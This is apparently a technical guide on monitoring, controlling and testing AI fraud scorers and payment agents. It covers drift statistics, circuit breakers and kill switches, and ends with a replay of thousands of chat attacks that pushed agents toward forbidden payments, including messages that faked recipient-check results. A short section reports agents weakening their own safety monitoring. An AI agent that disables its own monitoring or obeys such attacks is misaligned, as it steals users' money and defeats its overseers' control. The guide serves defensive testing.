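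Solozobov tested how much the faster signals can reveal in the meantime by making controlled changes to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud dataset. A monitor that combined several signals detected every change to the mix of payments, but never detected the change that kept the mix the same and altered which payments were fraudulent. That could happen if thieves began buying $100 pairs of shoes through accounts with long, ordinary histories. A more sensitive monitor would not help, because the data it uses would look the same as before.

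A company can shorten the blind period by investigating some approved payments straight away. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 500 a day would contain only about one fraud every two days. Staff will find more if they take most of the sample from payments that scored just below the cut-off. An agent's mistakes are easier to find early because its user knows what they asked for. A receipt on the user's phone after each purchase can prompt a complaint within minutes.

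### Measuring a shift in scores

The *population stability index* (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved. A company divides its fraud scores into bands and compares the share of payments in each band during a reference period, p, with the share now, q. The index adds up one term for each band:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q).

It is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. In this example, the company blocks every payment in the high band.

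| Score band | Reference share | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 88% | 0.0004 |
| Middle | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| High | 2% | 4% | 0.0139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0143 |

The company in the example is blocking twice as many payments as before, but its PSI is only 0.014. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, and 0.25 or more calls for action.

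Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that these cut-offs have no statistical basis, because the chance of a false alarm depends on the number of bands and payments. Ba recommends multiplying the PSI by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of payments in the reference and current periods, and comparing the result with a standard chi-squared threshold. For three bands and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 5.99. If each period in the example has 10,000 payments, the result is about 72, so the shift is almost certainly real. If each has 500, the result is 3.6, which could easily be chance.

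Treating the reference shares as exact and multiplying by m alone raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 31% with five bands and two samples of equal size. The PSI also cannot be computed when a band is empty in one period, because the logarithm is undefined. Ba suggests a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which remains finite.

With millions of payments, almost any shift is statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice. A company therefore also needs to measure the consequences of a shift. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes how the fraud-detection company Sift did this when it replaced a model. Sift measured the relative change in the share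 of payments above each customer's cut-off. An increase of one percentage point in the share of payments sent for review gives staff 5% more work if the share was 20%, but triples their work if it was 0.5%. Sift flagged a change only when its whole confidence interval lay outside an acceptable range.

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a likely cause, since a popular sale and a fraud attack can both shift a fraud model's scores. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a monitor built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai that compares scores from roughly the last half-day with those from the three days before. After an alarm, it trains a second model to distinguish the recent payments from the earlier ones, and the signals this model relies on most help identify what changed. The researchers ran the monitor on more than 22 million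 transactions from five datasets and sent experts 100 of its reports. The experts found the detected events useful, but a review of alarms cannot show how many incidents the monitor missed.

Because the reference period moves, a fault that lasts longer than three and a half days would fill both of Feedzai's windows, and the difference between them would disappear. A company should therefore also compare current scores with a fixed period in which it knows the model worked.

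### Thresholds and false alarms

Approval rates vary by chance even when nothing is wrong. If a processor normally approves a share p of payments, the standard error of the approval rate in a window of n payments is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A common rule is to raise an alarm when the approval rate moves more than three standard errors from normal. If the processor normally approves 93% of payments, three standard errors are 0.77 percentage points in a window of 10,000 payments and 3.8 points in a window of 400.

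A fault that lowers the approval rate by two points, to 91%, will set off the alarm almost every time in the larger window but only about one time in ten in the smaller one. A processor with 400 payments every five minutes can pool an hour of them, which reduces three standard errors to 1.1 points. It would then catch the fall about 98% of the time, but only after the fault had lasted an hour.

By chance alone, the rate goes beyond three standard errors 0.27% of the time. Checking every five minutes means 288 checks a day, so each signal gives about 0.8 false alarms a day. A team with 20 signals would get about 16 a day and might soon stop reading them. If the processor requires two breaches in a row in the same direction, each signal gives about one false alarm every two and a half years, but detection takes five minutes longer.

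These figures are based on independent payments and a constant normal rate. In practice, approval rates differ between Monday lunchtime and Sunday night, and one merchant's faulty software can produce hundreds of related declines. A processor should compare each window with the same hour in earlier weeks and base the threshold on how much the rate varied across those weeks.

Raising a monitor's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) simulated a fraud model that began to treat one group of customers as riskier after retraining. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the monitor took an average of 18 batches of 1,000 payments to raise an alarm. With a threshold of four, it took 35 batches, and with a threshold of five, it missed 20% of faults.

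Their simulation also shows how an average can hide a fault. In the affected group, which made 30% of the payments, the share of legitimate payments that the model declined rose from 11% to 25%. Among everyone else, it fell from 11% to 5%. The overall decline rate stayed at 12.5% because the simulated company had adjusted its cut-off after retraining to keep that rate steady. Neither the overall decline rate nor the fraud losses set off an alarm in 200 batches. Aldridge and Krawciw's preferred measure, which reflects how far wrong decisions lie from the cut-off, set one off after 13 batches. However, it needs confirmed outcomes, so in practice it would lag by weeks.

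Tracking the decline rate separately for each group doesn't require knowing the outcomes of payments. Each batch contains about 300 payments from the affected group. Three standard errors for that many payments is just under six percentage points, so a rise of about 14 points would probably show in the first batch. The difficulty is knowing which groups to track. Checking fifty groups every five minutes at three standard errors would give about 40 false alarms a day. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for monitoring many signals at once, because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The procedure ranks the signals by how unlikely each result would be if nothing had changed, and requires stronger evidence as the number of signals grows.

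### What each minute costs

The amount a company stands to lose before it stops a fault is

exposure = r × v × (t₁ + t₂),

where r is the number of wrong payments per minute, v is their average value, t₁ is the time to detect the fault and t₂ is the time to stop the payments. Fifty wrong $40 payments a minute for 12 minutes cost $24,000. If detection takes six of those minutes and an employee needs the other six to read the alert and cut off the agent, an automatic cut-off would halve the loss. A cumulative cap of $10,000 would stop the agent after five minutes, even if nobody had detected the fault.

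A spending cap counts good payments as well as bad ones, so it has to leave room for normal business. If a company's agents usually spend $500 a minute, a cap of $10,000 in any 20 minutes would leave no room above their usual spending, while the same cap over any ten minutes allows twice the usual $5,000. If a fault then adds $2,000 a minute of wrong payments, the ten-minute total reaches the cap in two and a half minutes, after $5,000 of them.

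Slow faults can cost more than fast ones. One wrong $40 payment an hour is too small to affect any of the fast signals. If the company discovers it only through chargebacks 30 days later, it will have lost $28,800.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software between the payment system and the AI component that can block requests without waiting for a person to act. It has three states. Microsoft's *circuit breaker*, a guide for software developers, names them after electrical circuits, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed. An "open" breaker therefore blocks all requests, unlike a payment system that fails open, which lets payments through.

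| State | Microsoft's name | What the breaker does | When the state ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Closed | Passes requests to the component and counts recent failures | Failures exceed a threshold within a set period |
| Cut off | Open | Rejects requests immediately and runs a timer | The timer expires |
| Trial | Half-open | Lets a few requests through | Success restores the normal state; failure cuts the component off again |

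When the breaker cuts off a fraud scorer, a fallback model takes over. When it cuts off an agent, the agent's purchases wait.

A breaker that counts only errors and timeouts will not react to a scorer that returns wrong scores on time. A payment company should also have it monitor signals such as the approval rate and the payment value per minute. Cutting off a healthy component does more harm than sending an unnecessary alert, so the breaker needs a higher threshold than an alert does. If the threshold for the approval rate were five standard errors, or 1.3 percentage points in a window of 10,000 payments, chance alone would trip the breaker about once in 17 years if payments were independent. Related declines would make false trips more common.

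The trial state also needs adapting, because one successful reply shows that a server is running again but not that its scores are right. Instead, the recovering scorer can score several thousand payments while the fallback still makes the decisions, and staff can then compare the results from both.

If a circuit breaker let an agent send trial requests, those requests would be real purchases. According to Microsoft's developer blog, the breaker in its .NET software stays open, blocking requests, for five seconds by default. That is reasonable after a brief network fault, but an agent that had just overspent would be buying again five seconds later. An agent's breaker should stay open until a person resets it.

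Large payment systems run many copies of the same program. If each of ten copies has its own breaker that trips after $1,000 of suspicious payments, $10,000 can get through before all ten trip. Another developer guide, also titled *circuit breaker*, presents a simple design that relies on each copy's own memory, and advises against using it when the copies have to share one state.

### Knight Capital in 2012

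A trading loss at the US broker Knight Capital shows the danger of having no automatic stop and no plan for a manual one. The case involved ordinary software and share trading, not AI and payments. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August 2012, customer orders activated obsolete code on that server, which kept buying and selling after it had filled each order. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

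Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

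Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the obsolete code too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A company could compare the number of payments its agents make with the number of purchases its users requested. Three payments for one purchase would be suspicious even if each was small.

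### Using a kill switch

A circuit breaker reacts only to the signals its designers chose, so staff also need a kill switch. The company has to decide in advance who may use it. Any on-call employee in payment operations, fraud or security should be able to halt an agent without a second approver, because in the earlier example each minute spent finding one would cost $2,000. Restarting is less urgent and can require two people.

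The decision to halt payments is easier with a written rule, such as "halt if payment value stays at three times the normal level for two minutes and nobody can explain it". The switch should be able to stop one agent, every agent that uses a particular model, or all agent payments, because staff may hesitate if their only choice is to stop everything.

For fraud scorers, Aldridge and Krawciw propose a narrower automatic control that holds individual payments for human review. It acts when a signal inside the model, such as how far a payment lies from the training data, suggests that the score is unreliable. Fraudsters can learn about a model's final scores by trying many payments, but they can't observe this signal directly. Aldridge and Krawciw prefer holding a payment to declining it automatically, because automatic declines would hurt good customers. They did not test this control, and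 the workload for staff would depend on how often it holds payments. If it held 1% of 10,000 payments an hour, staff would have 100 to review every hour.

An agent's kill switch has to deal with payments that are already under way.

| Payment's state at the halt | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Requested, but not approved by the spending check | Refuse it |
| Approved, but not sent | Cancel the approval and confirm that no software can still use it |
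| Sent, with no reply | Ask the provider for its status under the original payment number, and keep the money reserved |
| Card payment authorised, but not captured | Ask the shop to void it if it is wrong |
| Card payment settled | Ask the shop for a refund, or dispute the payment if there are valid grounds |
| Instant transfer completed | Ask the receiving bank to return the money |

The company should block new payments before it starts on this list, as TrustBound does with its fence, or the list will keep growing. Some payments already in progress will still go through. At 50 payments a minute, on an instant rail that takes up to 20 seconds, there could be about 17 of these, adding roughly $670 to the loss.

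Duplicate orders are a particular danger after a halt, because a restarted agent may find an unfinished task and place the order again. The company should determine the outcome of every payment before restarting the agent, and give the agent a list of completed purchases. The spending check also has to keep its record of order numbers through the halt.

Before service resumes, staff should fix the cause and compare the company's records with the provider's full account statement. They also have to deal with the queue, since a two-hour halt at 50 requests a minute leaves 6,000 waiting. Releasing them all at once could trip the breaker again, and some would be out of date because the price had changed or the user had bought the item elsewhere. The company should discard expired requests and ask users whether they still want the others.

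The agent can then restart with a low cap, perhaps a tenth of the usual one, which staff raise in steps while the signals remain normal. Staff should compare those signals with data from before the fault, since data from the fault and the halt would distort the baseline.

### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

A kill switch is useful only if the agent cannot disable or bypass it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A payment agent that can edit its own settings might similarly remove a spending cap that stops it from finishing a purchase.

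The switch and the monitoring software should therefore run under separate credentials. The agent's account should have no permission to change their code, their thresholds or the list of people who receive alerts.

Stopping the agent's program may not stop its payments. Sub-agents may still be running, scheduled payments may still be due, and a signed mandate remains valid until it expires or the user revokes it. A kill switch should block the payments directly, by making the spending check refuse every request and telling the payment provider to block the agent's key or cards. The provider's block also stops payments that bypass the spending check.

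The company can also make payments depend on the monitor. The monitor sends the spending check a signed message every few seconds, and the check refuses payments if it has received no valid message for a minute. If a person or an agent switches off the monitor, payments stop within a minute. A crash would also stop payments, but only until staff restart the monitor.

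## Testing fraud models and fallbacks before release

A monitor or fallback model can also be faulty, and it is better to find the fault before an outage than during one. A payment company can look for such faults in six steps. The first four need not affect real payments, but the last two let the new model decide them. The numerical limit in the table is an example.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Result that should stop the release |
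|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past payments | Whether the model gives known frauds high scores | Fraud among declined payments; delays in the live system | The model catches less fraud than the current one when both block the same share of payments |
| Shadow test | Missing live data, slow replies, disagreements with the current model | Outcomes of payments the current model declines; reactions of customers and criminals | Live scores differ from replayed scores for the same payments, or staff cannot explain the disagreements |
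| Fault injection | Whether fallbacks take over and hand back | Faults that nobody thought of | Any duplicate or lost payment, or a fallback that answers too late |
| Load test | Delays and shortages at peak times | Whether the scores are right | More than 1 payment in 1,000 misses the time limit at twice the usual peak |
| Limited release | Effects on approvals, complaints and, weeks later, fraud | Small changes in fraud; how criminals respond to a full release | A fast signal crosses its limit, or fraud is clearly higher than under the current model |
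| Full release | Rare cases and criminals' response | What the old model would have done, unless it still decides some payments | The same as for a limited release |

### Replaying past payments

In a replay, the new model scores old payments, and engineers compare the scores with what happened later. The model must use only what the company knew at the time of each payment. Suppose one signal is the number of chargebacks on a card. If engineers look that number up today, it will include the chargeback that a fraudulent payment caused, and the model will look much better than it is.

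Saving the inputs at the time of each decision avoids this. The British bank Monzo stores the inputs and the decision every time a fraud control runs, according to InfoQ (2025). Monzo also writes each control so that its output depends only on its inputs, which lets engineers run a new control on old data before releasing the control.

A replay should also reproduce the delay before outcomes are known. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a fraud detector that revises its rules every week. In its replay, the detector receives a week's outcomes only two weekly cycles later, although the dataset already contains them. Real delays can be much longer. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured them at the payment company Ant International. For payments made in April and May 2026, 64% of the chargebacks arrived within 30 days, 85% within 60 and 94% within 90. A replay that includes last week's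 payments would therefore count many frauds as good payments.

Two models are comparable only if they flag the same number of payments, because any model can catch more fraud by flagging more. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026) reports that, at the same alert limit, JPMorganChase's model found more fraudulent wire transfers without flagging a higher dollar value.

If a model does no better than the current one in replay, there is little reason to go further. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) advises against live tests of a model that is not promising offline.

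### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, the new model scores live payments, but the company records its decisions without acting on them. This can expose problems that a replay hides, such as a signal that is always present in stored data but reaches the live model too late. It is harder to judge whether the new model's decisions are right.

| | Current model approves | Current model blocks |
|---|---|---|
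| New model approves | 98,700 | 300 |
| New model blocks | 300 | 700 |

The 300 payments that only the new model would block go through, so the company eventually learns which were fraudulent. If 120 were, the new model would have stopped 120 frauds that the current model missed and blocked 180 good payments that it allowed. But the company doesn't learn how many of the 300 payments that only the current model blocks were fraudulent.

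Ant International avoided this gap by letting the payments through. From 8 June to 2 August 2026, three models scored payments to small merchants without intervening. Han and colleagues then measured how much of the fraud was in the 0.5% of payments that each model scored highest. The share was 29.8% for the new model, TRIDENT-Seq, and 7.4% for the older tree-based model. An earlier replay for the same line of business gave 14.3% for TRIDENT-Seq and 6.9% for a similar tree-based model, so it ranked the models correctly but understated TRIDENT-Seq's lead. The drawback of the live test was that none of the three models stopped any fraud in it for eight weeks.

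Fallbacks need shadow tests too. Monzo's backup bank, Stand-in, has 18 software services, while its main system has more than 3,000. Stand-in uses separately written software and runs on a different cloud provider. Monzo sends a share of live payments to both systems and compares their decisions. It expects some differences but investigates any increase in case the systems are diverging.

Monzo goes beyond shadow testing. Each day, about 500 customers who open the app get Stand-in instead of the main system, and they can opt out, according to AWS's *Boosting resilience using a multicloud strategy with Monzo*. These tests cover payment decisions as a whole, and Monzo has not published how often the two systems disagree about fraud.

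### Measuring fraud among declined payments

Businesses eventually learn whether a payment they allowed was fraudulent, but they never learn this about a payment they declined. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) calls this problem selective labels. Stripe likewise warns merchants that if a rule would allow payments they now block, they cannot know which of those payments would have proved fraudulent.

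The problem grows when a company trains a new model on payments that the old one approved. Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud scorer, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of engineers who repeat the same training a year later and get a much worse model. The first model had been blocking the obvious frauds all year, so the new data contained few of them.

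The remedy is to release a random sample of the payments the model would block. Of 10,000 such payments, a company might release 5%, or 500. If 150 of those prove fraudulent, about 30% of the blocked payments were fraud. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/500) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The model therefore stopped roughly 3,000 frauds and turned away 7,000 good payments. For $100 card payments, this may still be worthwhile, since 30% is far above the break-even point of 4.8%. But the average could conceal a group just above the cut-off in which only 3% of payments are fraudulent, and the company should approve those.

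Each released payment represents 20 blocked ones, so the company can also estimate how much fraud the model catches. In Manapat's worked example, the model would block 100,000 of a million payments. The company releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 prove fraudulent, which implies that about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. A further 10,000 frauds score below the cut-off and go through, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. When training the next model, the company can give each released payment a weight of 20 to make up for the blocked frauds that would otherwise be missing from the data.

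The same sample supplies the data missing from the shadow test. Releasing 5% of the 300 payments that only the current model blocks would yield 15 payments, so the company would need a much longer period to collect enough.

### What the releases cost

If each payment is $100, the 150 frauds cost $15,000, plus any chargeback fees. The 350 good payments save $5 each in margin and goodwill, or $1,750, so the experiment costs about $13,250 before fees.

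A company can limit this cost by excluding the riskiest payments. The payment company Adyen settles a very small random share of payments regardless of what its risk check finds. Adyen's *Control traffic* lists the exceptions, which include payments of €2,000 or more, payments refused several times in a row and payments from high-risk countries. The results then don't apply to the excluded payments.

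Another way is to release fewer payments as the score rises, because the outcomes near the cut-off are the least certain. Each released payment then needs a weight of one divided by its chance of release. Manapat warns against making this chance too small, because a payment released with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window they covered.

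Manapat also suggests a monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud losses the company deliberately accepts. Because chargebacks arrive late, a strict cap has to count the value of all released payments rather than the losses so far. A $10,000 cap allows only 100 payments of $100, which raises the margin of error from 4 percentage points to 9. The company should spread these payments over the whole month, or the estimate will describe only the first few days.

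The random choice to release a payment should be made once for the whole checkout session. If a thief tries a card ten times and each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Repeated attempts by one person are also not independent, so counting them as if they were makes the calculated margin of error too small.

According to *Virtual Control Group* (2022), product or regulatory constraints often prevent companies from releasing suspicious payments, and the alternative, manual review, is labour-intensive and very noisy. Random release is also hard to justify for instant transfers because a customer could lose the money permanently. Instead, a bank can hold a sample of suspicious transfers and phone the customers.

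Deliveroo, a food delivery company, tested a milder change. In late 2022, it divided customers into two random groups for each of its busiest fraud rules. The rule sent one group to an identity check and exempted the other. Deliveroo's *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023) gives the formula for the net benefit of an exemption:

additional profit + check fees saved − additional chargeback costs − additional compensation.

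Many rules cost more than they saved. Deliveroo reports that changing them reduced identity checks by nearly 40% without increasing fraud risk, but it does not give the size of the groups or the amount of fraud in each.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection tests whether a fallback takes over when part of the system fails. Hyperswitch's *Chaos Testing* is a detailed plan for testing a payment switch, the software that routes payments to processors. Testers first measure normal performance and write down what they expect to happen. If one cache server fails, for example, more than 99.9% of payments should still succeed, and 99% of authorisations should take less than 800 milliseconds. Each test has an automatic stop condition. Testers start in a copy of the system and move to production only after clean results, testing one server at a quiet time. There must be no duplicate or orphaned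 payments at any stage.

The share of successful payments can be a misleading measure of whether a fraud scorer works. If the scorer fails open, letting payments through unchecked, more payments succeed and the system looks healthier. Testers should therefore include known frauds in the test traffic and count how many get through.

The plan below applies this method to a scorer with a total limit of 300 milliseconds and a timeout of 100 milliseconds per call.

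| Fault | How testers create it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider down | Block the connection to the provider | The software switches to a model trained without that data and does not fill the gap with zeros |
| Corrupted field | Send amounts in cents where the model expects dollars | An input check flags the field, and the software discards the affected scores |
| Slow model | Add 200 milliseconds to every reply | Calls time out after 100 milliseconds, and the fallback answers within the limit |
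| Model service gone | Stop every copy of the service | The circuit breaker cuts off the service, retries stop, and the fallback scores every payment |
| Fallback gone | Stop the main model and the fallback | Fixed rules decide, and approvals of unscored payments stop at the agreed total |
| Monitoring gone | Stop the monitor's messages | A separate alarm reaches staff within a minute, and any limited release goes back to the old model |
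| Return to normal | Restart the main model during live traffic | The model scores payments in shadow, then takes them back in steps, with none lost or duplicated |

Tests for corrupted data should be the most varied, because corruption is harder to detect than missing data. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) gives the example of a team that makes the age field on a registration page optional. Nothing breaks, but a fraud model that relies on age performs worse. Outside suppliers can cause the same problem. Headout's *Surviving the Whispers of Third-Party Betrayal* describes a night when a fraud-detection partner returned corrupted data without errors or warnings.

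Testers should give the fallback the same bad data as the main system. In August 2023, one flight plan caused a critical error in the main system at NATS, the UK's air traffic control company. The backup then processed the plan in the same way and failed too. *How Monzo tolerates full cloud outages* (Lawson and Chatfield, 2025) uses the case to explain why Monzo's backup has different software.

Published test results mostly concern servers and databases. Hyperswitch measured recovery times of two to four minutes for its database, less than one minute for its cache and two to five minutes for a switch to a complete second system. At a processor with 10,000 payments an hour, the fallback would have to decide more than 800 payments during a five-minute recovery. Paddle, which runs billing for software companies, involved ten engineering teams in tests of timeouts and unavailable services. Staff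 also need practice, and the payment company GoCardless runs planned exercises that range from losing a server to responding to a compromised laptop, according to Lopes in *All fun and games until you start with GameDays*.

Testers can easily overlook the return to normal service, when a payment that began in the fallback may end in the main system. For instance, the fallback approves a card payment, the shop's terminal loses its connection, and Mastercard sends the recovered main system a reversal for a payment it has no record of. Monzo handles this by having Stand-in send the main system a record of every decision. The main system applies these decisions without reassessing them and can accept the records in any order. Testers should try such a reversal and check that the customer gets the money back exactly once.

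Monzo switched on every part of Stand-in for all customers for the first time in August 2024, during an outage of about an hour that affected most of the bank's systems. Customers could still check their balances, make bank transfers and pay by card. According to Monzo, engineers turn Stand-in off manually and can move the app's traffic back gradually.

### Load tests

A model that works at 100 payments a second may fail at 1,000. The average number of payments in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. At 1,000 payments a second and 50 milliseconds each, 50 are in progress at once. If replies slow to 100 milliseconds, that number doubles to 100, even though payments are arriving at the same rate. A service that can handle only 80 at once will then build up a queue, which will slow replies further.

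The test should cover the whole path, not just the model. Ant International allows 250 milliseconds for a payment from end to end, and retrieving the customer's history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds of that. Han and colleagues report that TRIDENT-Seq then takes 47 milliseconds on average and no more than 80 for 99% of payments, within a limit of 120.

The fallback needs its own load test, because it normally handles almost no payments and then suddenly receives all of them. Testers can also introduce a fault during the load test. Santander engineers put their system under full load, shut down one of three data centre zones, measured the effects and fixed the problems they found, according to slides published by the database company Cockroach Labs. When overheating later caused a zone to fail, the system kept processing payments.

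A successful test soon becomes outdated as traffic grows and software changes. Stripe moved from manual load tests to automated and then continuous ones, according to slides from a 2019 conference of the computing association USENIX. As Black Friday approaches, the e-commerce company Shopify runs load tests and failure exercises more often and makes fewer changes to its software.

### Limited release

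In a limited release, the new model decides a small random share of payments, while the current model decides a comparison group of the same size. The same sales, holidays and fraud attacks affect both groups, so a difference between them is probably due to the model.

Fraud is so rare that the groups have to be large. Let p₁ be the current fraud rate and p₂ the higher rate the company wants to detect. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase (80% power), each group needs

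n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

payments. Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% takes about 78,000 payments in each group. The expected difference is only 39 frauds, 117 in one group and 78 in the other. A rise to 0.20% would take about 24,000 payments per group, but a rise to 0.11% would take more than 1.6 million.

A processor that handles 10,000 payments an hour and sends 5% of them to the new model would reach 78,000 in six and a half days, but would then have to wait for chargebacks. If only 64% have arrived when it compares the groups, it needs about 120,000 payments in each group for the same statistical power. Frauds also tend to come in bursts. If each thief makes five fraudulent payments and all five fall in the same group, the processor needs about five times as many payments.

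Test results can be uncertain even with heavy traffic, as they were at Ant International. From June to October 2026, the company randomly assigned about 28 million payments to three models. The models for small merchants began making real decisions on 3 August. For those merchants, the value of chargebacks was 28% lower with TRIDENT-Seq than with the tree-based model, but the 95% interval ran from 11% to 42%. Han and colleagues counted outcomes up to 25 October, so chargebacks on the newest payments had only 11 days to arrive. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 30-day test at the same company. If the researchers stopped counting on the last day, well over a third of the eventual chargebacks had probably not yet arrived.

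In the first days, the company therefore has to rely on faster signals to catch problems. It can compare the two groups' approval rates, response times and complaints, and return to the current model if a difference exceeds the limit set for it.

The company can also cap the possible loss directly. If the current model scores the new model's payments in shadow, the company can identify those that the new model approves but the current one would have blocked. Any additional fraud must come from these payments. In the earlier shadow test, they made up 0.3% of the total, which would be 36 of the 12,000 payments that the new model decides each day. At $100 each, they are worth $3,600. A cap of $10,000 on their total value would stop the release on the third day unless the company raised it, and a faulty model that approved ten times as many would reach the cap within hours.

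### Full release

Criminals have little reason to adapt to a model that decides 5% of payments, since exploiting a weakness in it works only one time in 20. After a full release, exploiting the weakness works every time, so the company should raise the share in steps, perhaps from 5% to 25% and then to 100%, and watch the fast signals for several days at each step.

The old model should remain ready to take over until most chargebacks from the first weeks have arrived, which would take about 90 days if they arrive as quickly as Ant International's. It can also keep handling 1% or 2% of payments during that time. Without this comparison group, staff could not tell whether a rise in fraud in December came from the new model or from the Christmas season. Staff also have to keep releasing some blocked payments at random, because they still cannot see how the payments that the new model declines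 would have turned out.

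## Testing payment agents against errors and attacks

A company can test a fraud model on old payments because it knows how they turned out. A payment agent is harder to test this way because it chooses its own steps and reads new text on every task, some of it written by people trying to steal money. Testers therefore put the agent in a simulated bank and watch which payments it makes. They need attacks to find out whether outsiders can misuse the agent, and legitimate tasks to measure how often it makes mistakes and how often the safeguards block a valid purchase.

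### Replaying 4,371 attacks

*APort Vault* compares the results of the same attacks with and without a spending check. The attacks came from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool. Between March and August 2026, participants chatted with a payment agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it break its payment policy. They produced 4,371 usable attacks in 1,128 sessions. Each session was one participant's attempt.

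Uchi Uchibeke, who also wrote the Open Agent Passport specification, replayed the attacks on 14 models from eight companies. The attacks spanned five policy levels. Each model received the attacker's last message alone and, in a separate run, the whole series of messages. Of 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Runs without the check in which the agent requested a payment |
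|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | 10.9% |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three approved recipients | 3.0% |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one approved recipient, with a daily cap | 0.1% |
| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one approved recipient, with a daily cap and an audit code | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 25.3% |

A payment request is not necessarily a failure. At Level 4, the agent had instructions to process documented payments to the approved recipient, and nearly all of its requests were for that recipient. At Level 5, the agent had instructions to call the payment tool and an assurance that a guard would stop it. Levels 2 to 4 provide the useful comparison because the policy at those levels allowed some recipients and forbade others.

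| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some models did not complete every run. In the 68,970 cases that ran both ways, forbidden payments fell from 105 to 0, while the number of runs with a payment request hardly changed. The attacks still fooled the models, but the check refused 148 requests to pay a forbidden recipient.

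In the most damaging type of attack, the attacker's message imitated the result of a recipient check that had never taken place. Without the spending check, 103 attempts of this type led to 112 of the 140 forbidden payments, on seven of the 14 models. The spending check was unaffected because it looked up the recipient itself and did not use the conversation.

### How to read the zero

A result of zero failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that gives

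p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

The 69,297 runs are not independent, because attacks from one session resemble each other and each attack ran on many models. Without the check, one session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, and ten sessions accounted for 90% of them. It is therefore safer to apply the rule to the 790 sessions, which gives a limit of 3/790, or 0.38% per session. Applying it to all the runs would give a limit of 0.004%.

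Without the check, 24 of the 790 sessions (3%) led to a forbidden payment on at least one model. The evidence therefore supports a reduction to about an eighth of that rate or less. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, 38 times the number of sessions tested. If one trial failed, the number needed would rise to about 47,000.

Testers may have better uses for their time than more conversations of the same kind. The check is fixed code, so its likely weaknesses are programming faults, wrong policies and ways to bypass it, rather than susceptibility to persuasion. Testers can look for these by sending unusual requests directly to the check, such as negative amounts, near-identical recipient names and several payments at once.

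### Reservations about the result

Uchibeke, whose company develops the check, designed, ran and analysed the test. Other people can recalculate the main counts from the published data and scoring code, but nobody independent chose the policies or the attacks. The bank was simulated and had one payment tool. At Level 4, the tested check also required a confirmation code that the published policy does not enforce, so the result at that level does not fully apply to the published version.

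The participants typed their attacks into a chat. They did not corrupt the agent's tools or plant instructions on a shop's website, so the contest covered only a few of the attack routes that Mao and colleagues describe in their survey.

The tests also included no legitimate tasks. The 25,370 runs with completed payments show that the check did not refuse everything, but 24,814 of them were at Level 4, where only one recipient was allowed. These runs don't show how often the check would refuse a legitimate purchase from an unfamiliar shop.

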